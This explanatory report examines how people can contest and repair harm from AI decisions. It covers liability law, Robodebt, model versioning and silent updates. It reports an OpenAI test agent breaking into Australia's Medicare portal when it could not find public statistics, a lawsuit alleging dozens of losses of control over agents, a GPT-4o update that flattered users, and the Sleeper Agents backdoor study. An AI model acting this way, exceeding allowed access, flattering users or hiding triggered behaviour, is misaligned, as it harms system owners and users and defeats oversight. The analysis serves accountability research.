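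### The Medicare portal breach

People can challenge what an AI system does only if they know about it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the agency that ran the site did not find out for almost three months.

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. According to a company statement reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model was supposed to use published statistics to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When it had trouble finding those statistics, it got into non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

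Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing old training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for security tips from the public |
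| 11 September | Agency staff see the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness in the portal is real |

The email came 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it. Until then, Services Australia could not ask OpenAI for an explanation and had no reason to look for the weakness the agent had used. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI took longer to tell other agencies whose websites its models had accessed, notifying New South Wales's crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*.

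The emailed notice also seems to have been wrong about credentials, such as passwords or access keys. It said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed any, but the company's public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have decided that it had no passwords to change.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better. It had offered from the start to brief the agency and share evidence, and nothing published so far shows that the delay destroyed any records. The delay therefore postponed the challenge but did not prevent it. Someone in Dana's position could easily fare worse, because a letter that arrived 83 days after the decision might be too late for an appeal.

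Australia has not yet fixed a deadline for reports like this. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One asks it to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), this recommendation creates no new duty and has no start date. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) overstated it by presenting reporting as something the government would require.

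### Changes to the procedure

None of these disputes provides a comparison between procedures, so the case for changing a procedure rests mainly on what went wrong without the change. The need for prompt notice seems clearest. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes how the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban distinguish a contestation standard, which only grants a right to contest, from a contestation rule, which also fixes details such as notice and time limits. The Medicare breach supports having a rule. The time limit for giving notice should run from when the organisation discovers the problem, and the notice should go to a named contact. For a decision like Dana's, the time to appeal should run from the day she receives the letter.

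The same article argues that the operator of an AI system should have to prove that a contested decision was fair. The council would then have to show that the payroll record was Dana's. This would also make secrecy less useful. In Houston, teachers could not examine the proprietary scores their school district used to evaluate them. In a 2017 settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss anyone on the basis of scores they could not challenge. Under a rule like that, an organisation can keep its formula secret only if it does not use it against people.

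As the A-level case suggests, organisations should also have a backup method ready for making the decision. If the council has no caseworkers left who can assess a claim, suspending the agent could delay everyone's payments, so an appeal body may hesitate to order a suspension.

Finally, an order to change a system needs a deadline and someone to check that the change is made. In Idaho, the court appointed a supervisor more than seven years after the settlement. Appointing one in 2017 might have saved the claimants some of that time, though the court would still have had to be willing to enforce the deadline.

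## Reparability: correcting, compensating and preventing a repeat

When Dana wins her appeal, her housing benefit restarts, but she still has to find out who will compensate her for the six months she went without it. The agent may also confuse other people who share a name and a birthday. Reparability covers both problems.

*Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar idea, "redressability", which means having ways to put things right or pay compensation when a system's actions turn out badly. The paper includes it in a checklist for organisations, with mostly yes-or-no answers. The council could tick "yes" for having a compensation fund even if the fund had never paid anybody.

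### What Dana could get

Redress is the most common of the four remedies that Gibbons distinguishes. It gives people what they were originally entitled to, either by correcting the error or by some other means. Sanctions and compensation can also follow fairly quickly. Cranefield and Oren explain that a guarantee of non-repetition takes longer because it may involve new laws, budgets, training and monitoring, as well as telling the public the full truth about what happened.

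Repaying the 3,600 in missed payments is redress, because Dana was always entitled to the money. Compensation covers the losses she suffered from not having it. Suppose she paid 200 in late fees and 900 to move, and her new flat costs 150 a month more for the next two years. These losses add 4,700 to the missed payments, for a total of 8,300. If the council repays only the 3,600, she is still 4,700 worse off.

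Nobody can simply give Dana her flat back, because the landlord has probably let it to someone else, and evicting that tenant would harm someone who did nothing wrong. The council could find her a similar flat nearby as redress by other means, but if her children have already changed schools, it may come too late to help much. If her payments had continued during the appeal, she might never have needed another flat.

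A sanction gives Dana nothing directly. Disciplining the head of benefits for waiving the check on matched records might make other officials more careful, and Dana might find it satisfying. Fining the council is harder to defend, since the money could come out of the budget that funds housing benefit.

### Repairing the system

To prevent a repeat, the supplier could make the agent's search compare tax numbers, and the council could bring back the check. These changes would protect future claimants but wouldn't compensate people already harmed. To find them, someone could search the log for every benefit the agent stopped after matching two records with different tax numbers. The council could then repay those people without waiting for them to appeal.

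These repairs are easy because the developer's model was not at fault. When the fault is in the model itself, the quickest repair is often a rollback to an earlier version. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Rollback works only when an earlier version without the fault still exists.

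Developers can also retrain a model from scratch without the data that caused the problem. This is the most dependable way to remove that data's influence, but it can be very expensive, and somebody has to know which data to leave out. A cheaper option is to train the existing model further.

A small amount of further training is sometimes enough to correct a model's behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied models that had begun to behave badly in general after training on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code. Training on a few hundred good examples restored their good behaviour.

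Correction can also fail without anyone noticing. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. Training a model against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes made it better at recognising its trigger, so it looked safer than it was. The researchers had planted the fault deliberately, so an accidental one might be easier to remove.

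Removing knowledge has proved difficult too. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested methods that make a model forget particular material while preserving its other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. That figure rose to 83% when the researchers compressed the models by storing their numbers less precisely, a routine way to make them cheaper to run. Much of the knowledge had evidently never been removed. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion after training on ten unrelated examples brought back most of the dangerous abilities that one well-known method had apparently removed.

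These models are old, and newer methods may do better, but the results suggest how to test a repair. Besides repeating the question that exposed the fault, testers should try to bring the fault back, and should test the version that people will use, after any compression. Where possible, it is safer still to put a check outside the model. The payment system could block any attempt to stop someone's benefit when the tax numbers differ, whatever the agent concluded, and that check would keep working when the developer changed its model.

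### What an apology from a machine is worth

The council's agent could write Dana a moving apology in a few seconds, but philosophers who study apologies expect more. In *Moral Repair* (2006), Margaret Urban Walker describes repair after wrongdoing as restoring people's trust in shared standards and in one another's willingness to keep them. In *I Was Wrong* (2008), Nick Smith says a full apology includes an agreed record of what happened, acceptance of blame, a commitment to do better, and redress. He also thinks it has to come from whoever was to blame.

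The agent could help correct the record by retrieving the log entry with the two tax numbers. But it has no money for redress, and it cannot commit itself to doing better because the supplier and the developer decide what it will be like next month. It also did not waive the check. If Dana got an apology from the agent and nothing from the head of benefits, she might reasonably feel that the council had made its software apologise in its place.

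Experiments on machine apologies mostly measure whether people trust the machine again. In *Lying About Lying* (Rogers, Webber and Howard, 2023), people in a driving simulator took a friend to hospital while a robot assistant falsely warned them about police ahead. The robot then gave one of several responses. None of the apologies fully restored trust, but a simple "I'm sorry" did better than apologies that admitted the deception. Among people the robot had told about the lie, an explanation of why it had lied worked best.

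Kim and Song (2021), in *How Should Intelligent Agents Apologize to Restore Trust?*, instead studied apologies for bad investment advice. A humanlike adviser regained more trust by blaming itself, while a machinelike one did better by blaming outside causes. In both experiments, the apology that restored the most trust was not necessarily the most honest or the most accurate about blame. A company that designed its apologies to maximise trust might therefore produce ones that Walker and Nick Smith would consider nearly worthless.

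Dana would be better off with a plain council letter that admitted the waiver, explained what had changed and enclosed the money. Software could draft it, as long as a person with the authority to make those commitments read it and meant it.

### Fault, strict liability and insurance

The law already has ways to deal with harm caused by things that can't be sued. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, explain that the law normally traces the harm back to a person, such as the manufacturer of a faulty product or the owner of an animal. If the harm can't be traced to anyone, the law treats the event as an act of God. AI systems count as things wherever the law has addressed the question.

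Under fault liability, the person behind the thing pays only if they were careless. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for this, in which someone is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden is smaller than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that comparing tax numbers would cost the supplier 20,000 a year. If the agent would be expected to wrong ten people a year without this check, each losing 8,300 as Dana did, the expected loss is 83,000 and the supplier is careless. If it would be expected to wrong only one, the expected loss is 8,300, so the supplier did nothing wrong by this test and that person has to bear the loss.

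Under strict liability, the supplier pays in both cases. It might still not compare tax numbers in the second case, because paying 8,300 is cheaper than spending 20,000. So strict liability does not always make a system safer, but the victim doesn't pay for the supplier's saving. Dana also doesn't have to prove what a careful supplier would have done. One objection is that a supplier pays even when it took every sensible precaution, which may raise prices or keep useful products off the market. Another is that nobody at a strict liability hearing might ever ask why anyone waived the check.

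Insurance spreads the cost. If 500 councils each paid 400 a year into a fund, it could pay 24 claims the size of Dana's each year. An insurer might charge less to councils that check matched records, though a council with generous cover might stop checking. Cover is not automatic, and the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), which discusses the EU's new liability rules, advises companies to check whether their policies cover software, lost data and psychological injury.

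### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends the European Union's strict liability for defective products to software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to cover earlier products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

Not all countries will meet the deadline. With less than four months left, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Germany published its law on 27 October. Austria had consulted on a draft, but its government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, as Januschewsky reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). People generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so someone harmed in a country that misses the deadline may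 have to rely on existing national law, which the courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

Under the EU Directive, software is now a product whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud. According to the recitals, the explanatory notes at the front, providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

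The Directive covers a much narrower range of harm. A person can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and for the loss of data they don't use for work. Financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not enough by themselves. If an AI agent deletes someone's family photographs, the manufacturer may have to pay to recover them, but if it sends their savings to a fraudster, the Directive gives them no claim. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the bank JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses themselves.

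Dana's missing 3,600 is a purely financial loss, and so, probably, is the loss of a flat she rented. The Directive would give her nothing for either. She would have to rely on benefits law for the back payment, and on data protection law or ordinary fault liability for the rest. (In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.)

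If Dana had become seriously depressed after losing her home, the Directive might let her claim for the illness and for any wages she lost because of it, provided that the supplier had released its agent after 8 December. She would still have to persuade a court that the agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test fits a car's brakes naturally, but it is less clear how a court would apply it to software whose mistakes cause harm through a bank account and a landlord.

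Dana could claim compensation from the supplier, as the manufacturer. The council's waiver of the check would not reduce her compensation, and nothing in the supplier's contracts could limit her claim. The developer would be liable only if its model was itself defective, and it could avoid liability by showing that the problem lay in the supplier's design. Here it probably did, since the search ignored tax numbers. If both companies were liable, Dana could claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide the cost.

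Dana would first have to show the court enough to make her claim plausible, and the two tax numbers might be enough. The court could then order the supplier to hand over relevant evidence. It would have to limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate, and it could protect trade secrets by restricting who saw them. It could also require the supplier to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which would help if the supplier first handed over 40,000 pages of logs. Reed Smith thinks companies may have to compile an explanation instead of just copying files.

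Dana would still have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the court would presume some of this in certain situations:

| What Dana establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The supplier failed to disclose relevant evidence | The agent was defective |
| The agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The agent was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The agent was defective |
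| The agent was defective, and the harm is typical of such a defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The supplier can try to disprove any of these, for example by arguing that depression is not a typical result of a poor database search.

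The first presumption should make companies much less inclined to withhold records. But the duty covers only evidence the defendant has, so a supplier that never kept a log may have nothing to disclose. Dana would then probably have to rely on the last row of the table, and whether it helps her depends largely on what counts as excessively difficult. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that seems easier to satisfy, and Reed Smith suggests that courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows this.

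A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product was still under its control. A manufacturer counts as having control for as long as it can update the software.

Releasing an improved version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so Dana could not win just by pointing out that the developer replaced its model on 1 April. This seems sensible, because a company might otherwise delay a repair for fear that a court would treat it as an admission of fault.

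According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. But the Directive excuses a manufacturer that can prove the defect was impossible to discover given the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of AI models may well try to use this defence, since researchers keep finding behaviour in models that nobody had looked for. The courts will have to decide how the two rules interact. The answer may vary between countries, because the Directive lets member states restrict the defence, and Finland plans to continue excluding it.

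### California's suit against OpenAI

Governments can also seek remedies on the public's behalf. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that it has told his office of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing.

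An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The spokesperson added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants orders to stop the alleged practices, penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of improperly obtained money, and the surrender of any profits from the violations.

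The size of the penalties would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as one violation each and held both defendants responsible for all of them, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each customer who read a misleading statement about safety, the total could be enormous.

In Gibbons's terms, the state is mainly seeking sanctions and a guarantee of non-repetition. Hugging Face had to investigate the attack and repair its systems, but it would probably have to bring its own claim to recover those costs, since OpenAI got no money from it through the attack. The orders could matter most, if the court can work out what to put in them. Bonta complains that OpenAI has refused to give his office details of all the incidents, and it is hard to order a company to prevent something when nobody outside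 it knows exactly what went wrong.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two governments have tried to repair harm to hundreds of thousands of people like Dana. Neither disaster required advanced AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly among 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while claiming benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed unemployment benefit in the second appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming, and the government then demanded repayment.

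In June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund this money and cancel the remaining debts, and the settlement added A$112 million in compensation, an average of less than A$300 for each person who had paid.

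A royal commission later found out much more about what officials had known. In September 2025, ten years after the scheme began, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Sanctions were weaker. In 2024, an official inquiry concluded that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct, but it was too late to discipline those who had already left.

The Dutch tax authority spent more than a decade wrongly accusing parents of childcare benefit fraud. It often demanded the entire benefit back, which could come to tens of thousands of euros, because of small errors such as a missing signature. From 2013 it used risk-scoring software to help choose which applications to check, and one of the factors was whether the applicant was Dutch. The government promised €30,000 to each parent it had wronged, then resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

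By 2025, almost 70,000 parents had applied, and officials had recognised just over 40,000 of them as victims. The government initially set aside about half a billion euros, but the cost rose to several billion. Parents who had lost more than €30,000 could apply for the rest, and many waited years for a decision.

Much of Robodebt's redress was relatively simple because the government's accounts showed what each person had paid, so it could refund most people without asking them to apply. No such record exists of what a false accusation does to someone's job, health or marriage. The Dutch flat payment was an attempt to compensate people without one, and it gave the same €30,000 to a parent who had lost €3,000 as to one who had lost €90,000. That seems reasonable for the sake of speed, but only if the parent who lost €90,000 can get the rest without another long wait.

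Governments could pay the affected families and admit what they had done, but some of the harm was beyond repair. The royal commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. In the Netherlands, the authorities took more than 2,000 children of affected parents into care at some point, although researchers have not established how many of those cases the scandal caused.

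### Small losses and empty pockets

Some harm goes uncompensated because nobody loses enough to complain. If a council's AI agent underpaid 200,000 people by 3 a month, it would withhold 7.2 million a year. Each person would lose only 36, so an appeal would hardly be worth the time. Payment records could solve this, because the council could use them to calculate and refund what it owed everyone. Without such records, a group claim or a regulator might be the only realistic option.

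Sometimes nobody can identify the individual victims. Suppose that recruitment software lowers the chance of an interview from 10% to 8% for 1,000 applicants from one part of a city. About 20 of them miss an interview because of the software, but nobody can tell which 20. A court that requires each applicant to prove that the software caused them to miss an interview may award compensation to none of them. Dividing the value of 20 interviews among all 1,000 would be fairer, though most of them would receive a small sum for a loss they didn't suffer.

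A person can also win a claim against a company that cannot pay. If Dana's supplier had 50,000 in the bank and owed 8,300 each to 40 people, they would get about 1,250 each, even if no one else had a claim on the money. A company run by AI agents might have even less. The Directive allows member states to use compensation schemes, preferably without relying on public money, when those liable are insolvent or no longer exist, but it does not require any state to have one. Councils could protect people like Dana by refusing to buy from suppliers without adequate insurance. They could also compensate victims themselves and then try to recover the money from the supplier, so that the council rather than Dana would bear the loss if the supplier could not pay.

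## Continuity of the system: whether the thing questioned is the thing that acted

If the appeal body asks the council to run Dana's case through the agent again, the result may not show whether the March decision was right. The agent has kept its name, but it has run on a different model since 1 April. If it doesn't stop her benefit this time, the old version might still have had a good reason to stop it. If it stops the benefit again, the March decision could still be wrong, because the supplier's search ignores tax numbers and would probably return file B whichever model was in use. The payroll records may have changed too. If the stranger in file B has since left that job, the search might find nothing, and it would look as if the agent had never confused that person with Dana.

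Even the original model might not repeat its decision, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose it would stop Dana's benefit in 30% of runs on the same files. A single rerun would probably leave the benefit in place and hide the problem, but there is only about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) that ten reruns would all do so. Repeated runs would therefore help, provided that the appeal body still had the original model. Many providers offer settings that make a model's output less random, but *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that these settings do not guarantee that the same model is still running under the same name.

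Dana is lucky that log entry 88,412 shows the error without a rerun. If the agent had instead compared the two tax numbers and treated them as close enough, the appeal body would want to know how often the agent made that kind of mistake, which only tests on the old model could show.

### Azarang's four continuities

*From Traceability to Justifiability*, by independent researcher Rashid Azarang, sets out four conditions that should hold when an organisation moves an AI system from testing into use. The last column of this table applies them to the council on 1 April, assuming that the developer replaced the model and nobody at the council reacted.

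| Continuity | What it requires | At the council on 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | The software package in use is the one that passed the tests | Holds: the supplier's release 2.3 is unchanged |
| Behaviour | Everything that shapes behaviour is the same, including the code, model version, instructions, tools and settings | Breaks: the model is new |
| Evidence | The test results come from this configuration, not an earlier one | Breaks: the council still relies on tests of the old model |
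| Authority | Someone entitled to approve this configuration did so, and at the right point relative to the tests | Breaks: the head of benefits approved the old configuration |

An ordinary software check would cover only the package and find nothing wrong. That is enough for a system whose model, instructions and tools change only when its code does, but the council's agent can change without a change to its code.

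Some details, such as a system's address, should differ between the test and live versions, so a check that required a perfect match would fail every time. Azarang therefore wants organisations to list in advance which parts must stay the same and which may vary. The appeal body could use a similar list to compare the system of 3 March with the one the council shows it. A new search would matter in that comparison, though a new server probably would not.

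Azarang started from a real release process that approved an AI system based on fourteen test records. In all fourteen, the field identifying the system under test was blank. The only identifier that survived elsewhere was the same for two different releases.

### Why "version 3" is not enough

Entry 88,412 identifies the model as the developer's "version of 9 January". This is a nominal identifier, a label that people keep accurate by convention. If the developer had changed the model on 15 February without updating the label, the entry would look the same.

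A content-addressed identifier is a fingerprint calculated from the thing itself, using the same kind of hash function that protects the log. For the council's agent it might be

fingerprint = H(code + model + instructions + tool definitions + settings)

Suppose the supplier calls a configuration "version 3", and somebody later edits rule 14 to cover part-time work as well, without changing the version number. "Version 3" now refers to two different configurations. The fingerprint would change, perhaps from 7c41… to e09b…, so anyone who had kept the old one could tell that the configuration was different.

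But they could not tell what had changed, and nobody can rebuild a lost configuration from its fingerprint. The council also could not calculate the whole fingerprint itself, because the model is stored on the developer's computers. It would have to trust the developer to supply the model's part of the fingerprint correctly.

In practice, a model's label doesn't always reflect changes to the model. Azarang cites a study of the largest online collection of AI models, which found that about 41% of changes to models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation.

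### What 47 platforms record

In August 2026, Azarang reported a survey of the documentation of 47 platforms, of which 20 build and release software and 27 run AI models and agents. He checked what each platform records by default.

None of the 47 recorded a fingerprint of the full configuration by default, though two offered a partial fingerprint as an option. But 16 of the 27 model and agent platforms kept fixed version numbers for all or most of the configuration.

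Version numbers are useful, but some would not reveal every change to a system. On Google's Vertex AI, nobody can edit an old revision of an agent, but the revision stores the addresses of files rather than their contents, so a file could change while the revision stays the same. On Vercel, a customer's routing rules can send requests to a different model without changing the deployment's identity. Dify lets users delete old versions.

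Thirteen of the 20 software platforms recorded by default who approved a release and when, compared with 8 of the 27 model and agent platforms. So it may be harder to find out who approved the agent that stops people's benefits than who approved a change to the council's website.

Azarang also examined 30 public software projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. He chose 15 because they used tools that produce signed statements linking a released file to the process that built it. Five of the 15 published everything needed to check that link. Two released files for which he could find no signed statement. He could not judge the other eight, mostly because they published only source code on GitHub and put the finished software elsewhere. Most of the projects he could check had done what they promised, but the study covers only ordinary software files, not the configurations of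 AI agents.

Both studies appear in a preprint by a single author, who used the AI model Claude for the survey's gradings. A second round of grading took place without access to the first, but it could have repeated its mistakes. In the GitHub study, Azarang changed a rule after comparing the two rounds, and the change moved nine grades to "undetermined". The survey's main finding is easier to trust than the exact counts, because a company could refute it by pointing to a single page of its documentation. Azarang plans to repeat the survey by February 2027.

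### Changes that providers do not announce

Abraham and Bucknall reached a similar conclusion after examining nine companies that offer their own models and seven services that host other companies' models. They looked for ways to detect "silent updates", which are undisclosed changes that affect how a system behaves. A provider can make such an update without changing the model's weights, for instance by editing its hidden instructions, adjusting a safety filter or sending some requests to another model.

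All nine companies labelled their models with a version or date, but only two published a list showing which dated version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over nineteen months. A supplier that specified that name throughout would have used several different models without changing its own code.

Seven of the nine companies published safety measurements, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one it had measured. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, discusses "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can request "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report does not explain how these names correspond. Anthropic came closest because it named the fixed version it had tested, but customers still had to trust that they were getting that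 version.

Better identification is clearly possible. Replicate, one of the hosting services, gives each deployment a content-addressed identifier and keeps old versions available, so a tester can return later and confirm that nothing has changed. (Azarang's survey included Replicate too. Its identifier presumably does not cover everything that a customer adds around the model.)

Hosting services can also keep a model available after its developer withdraws it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Someone in Dana's position might find the old model this way. The hosted copy might not behave identically, because a host can add its own filters or store the weights less precisely.

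One author scored all the companies, although the other then checked the evidence for each score. The study also measures only what companies disclose, so a low score means that outsiders cannot check for changes, and the company may not have made any.

To reduce silent updates, Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log and disclose, within a fixed period, any change to components such as instructions, filters and routing. Larger changes in behaviour would require updated documentation or a new safety evaluation. They acknowledge that providers might tune a system to keep its answers to the official test questions steady while its other behaviour changed.

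### Detecting a different model from outside

A customer who suspects a change can test the model by sending it requests and studying the answers. Researchers developed these tests partly because a provider could save money by charging for a large model and secretly using a smaller or compressed one (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025). The provider could make this harder to detect by substituting the cheaper model for only some requests, or by giving the real model to anyone who seemed to be testing it.

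Detection has become cheap, at least for some models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried a statistical test on cases that included compressed, retrained and completely replaced models, and used it on three commercial services. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with a further difficulty, which is that honest providers run the same model in slightly different ways. The test works roughly as follows:

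1. The tester sends the service a few hundred requests and measures how likely the advertised model would have been to produce each answer.
2. The tester adjusts for differences that affect all the answers together, such as how random the provider has made the output.
3. The tester counts the answers that still look very unlikely.
4. The tester compares that count with the counts from legitimate ways of running the model. An unusually high count suggests that another model wrote some of the answers.

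This test detected a provider that substituted another model 10% of the time, using a few hundred requests that cost cents. It met its standard for avoiding false alarms on all 26 honest services. The tester has to calculate the likelihoods on their own computer, which presumably requires a copy of the advertised model. Few outsiders have one unless the developer has published the weights.

A test in September can examine only the model running in September, so to learn about 3 March, Dana would need answers collected around then. The supplier could send the same 300 questions every week and save the answers, which would cost very little and might narrow down when the model changed. But if a provider was substituting another model for 10% of requests, the test could not show whether Dana's file was in that 10%. The supplier would also have to check its contract, since Abraham and Bucknall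 found that six of the nine companies had terms that banned or might discourage this kind of testing.

### How long the evidence lasts

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. The period must also be "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. Six months is arguably too short for a system whose decisions people can appeal, since appeals often take longer.

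This duty does not apply yet. Amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026 set a start date of 2 December 2027 for uses like the council's. A system already in use by then falls under the rules only once its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. If the council had installed its agent in 2027, then for another two or three years it might have no duty under the Act to keep entry 88,412. Courts may well have to decide whether a new model counts as a significant change in design.

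According to a guide by the software company Flux Point Studios, the Act requires providers to keep documents about a system's design for ten years, twenty times the minimum for logs. The appeal body could therefore receive a full description of how the supplier's search was supposed to work, but no record of what it found on 3 March.

Models can become unavailable sooner than either. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but may give only about two weeks for a preview. It will shut down the GPT-5 version "gpt-5-2025-08-07" on 11 December 2026, six months after announcing the shutdown. When a model shuts down, so do the versions that customers have fine-tuned from it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations* page. Requests to the model fail after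 it is retired.

These notice periods help customers move to a new model, but they do little for people like Dana. An agent can make a decision on the last day of a notice period and run on a different model the next morning. If Dana's developer had given 60 days' notice, it would have come at the end of January, about a month before the agent stopped her benefit.

Claims for compensation can arrive much later. Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a person has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who could be liable. The right to sue also normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, unless the person has already started proceedings. The ten-year limit extends to 25 years for an injury that takes a long time to appear. Product Law Perspective (2026), a legal commentary site, advises companies to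 consider these periods in their record keeping.

Suppose that the supplier put its agent on the market on 1 January, and that Dana learned about the search and the supplier when she won her appeal on 3 September. If everyone kept records only for the AI Act's minimum periods, the evidence for her possible claims would look like this:

| Claim | Time limit | What evidence would remain |
|---|---|---|
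| Appeal to restore the benefit | Decided on 3 September | The log entry, which the council could delete from that day |
| Compensation from the council for losing the flat | Depends on national law, often several years | Perhaps the waiver, in the council's ordinary files |
| Compensation from the supplier for depression | Three years from 3 September | Design documents, but perhaps not the log entry |
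| Compensation from the supplier for an illness that appears much later | Up to 25 years after the agent went on the market | Perhaps nothing after the first ten years |

Only the appeal is sure to end before its main evidence can be deleted. If the appeal had taken a month longer, the council could have deleted the entry before the hearing without breaking the six-month rule.

Dana can protect her later claims by getting a copy of the log entry during the appeal. People who never appealed have no copy. The council could still search the log for others whom the agent wronged in the same way, but if it deletes entries after six months, it could lose more of their records each day it waits.

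### Keeping the evidence for longer

The simplest remedy is to keep logs until the relevant time limits have passed. Storage is cheap, since a million entries a year at 50 kilobytes each would take up 500 gigabytes after ten years, which fits on one ordinary disk. The risk to privacy is a much bigger concern, because the log also holds records of strangers like the person in file B, and somebody could steal or misuse them. The council could reduce this risk by keeping only the entries where the agent stopped or cut a payment, and by limiting who can open them.

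A litigation hold is more selective. It is an instruction to stop deleting anything relevant to a dispute, usually issued when someone complains or a claim seems likely. If Dana had appealed on 20 March, a hold could have reached the developer 12 days before it replaced the model. The council would have needed contracts that let it pass the instruction to the supplier and the developer. It could also set its software to lock the log entry and the agent's configuration whenever an appeal arrives. Neither measure helps someone who complains only after the deletion.

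Regulators can sometimes order something similar. The July 2026 amendments allow the EU's AI Office to make companies it supervises keep the data and documents it needs to check whether they are following the AI Act. Such an order might not cover evidence that matters only to Dana's compensation.

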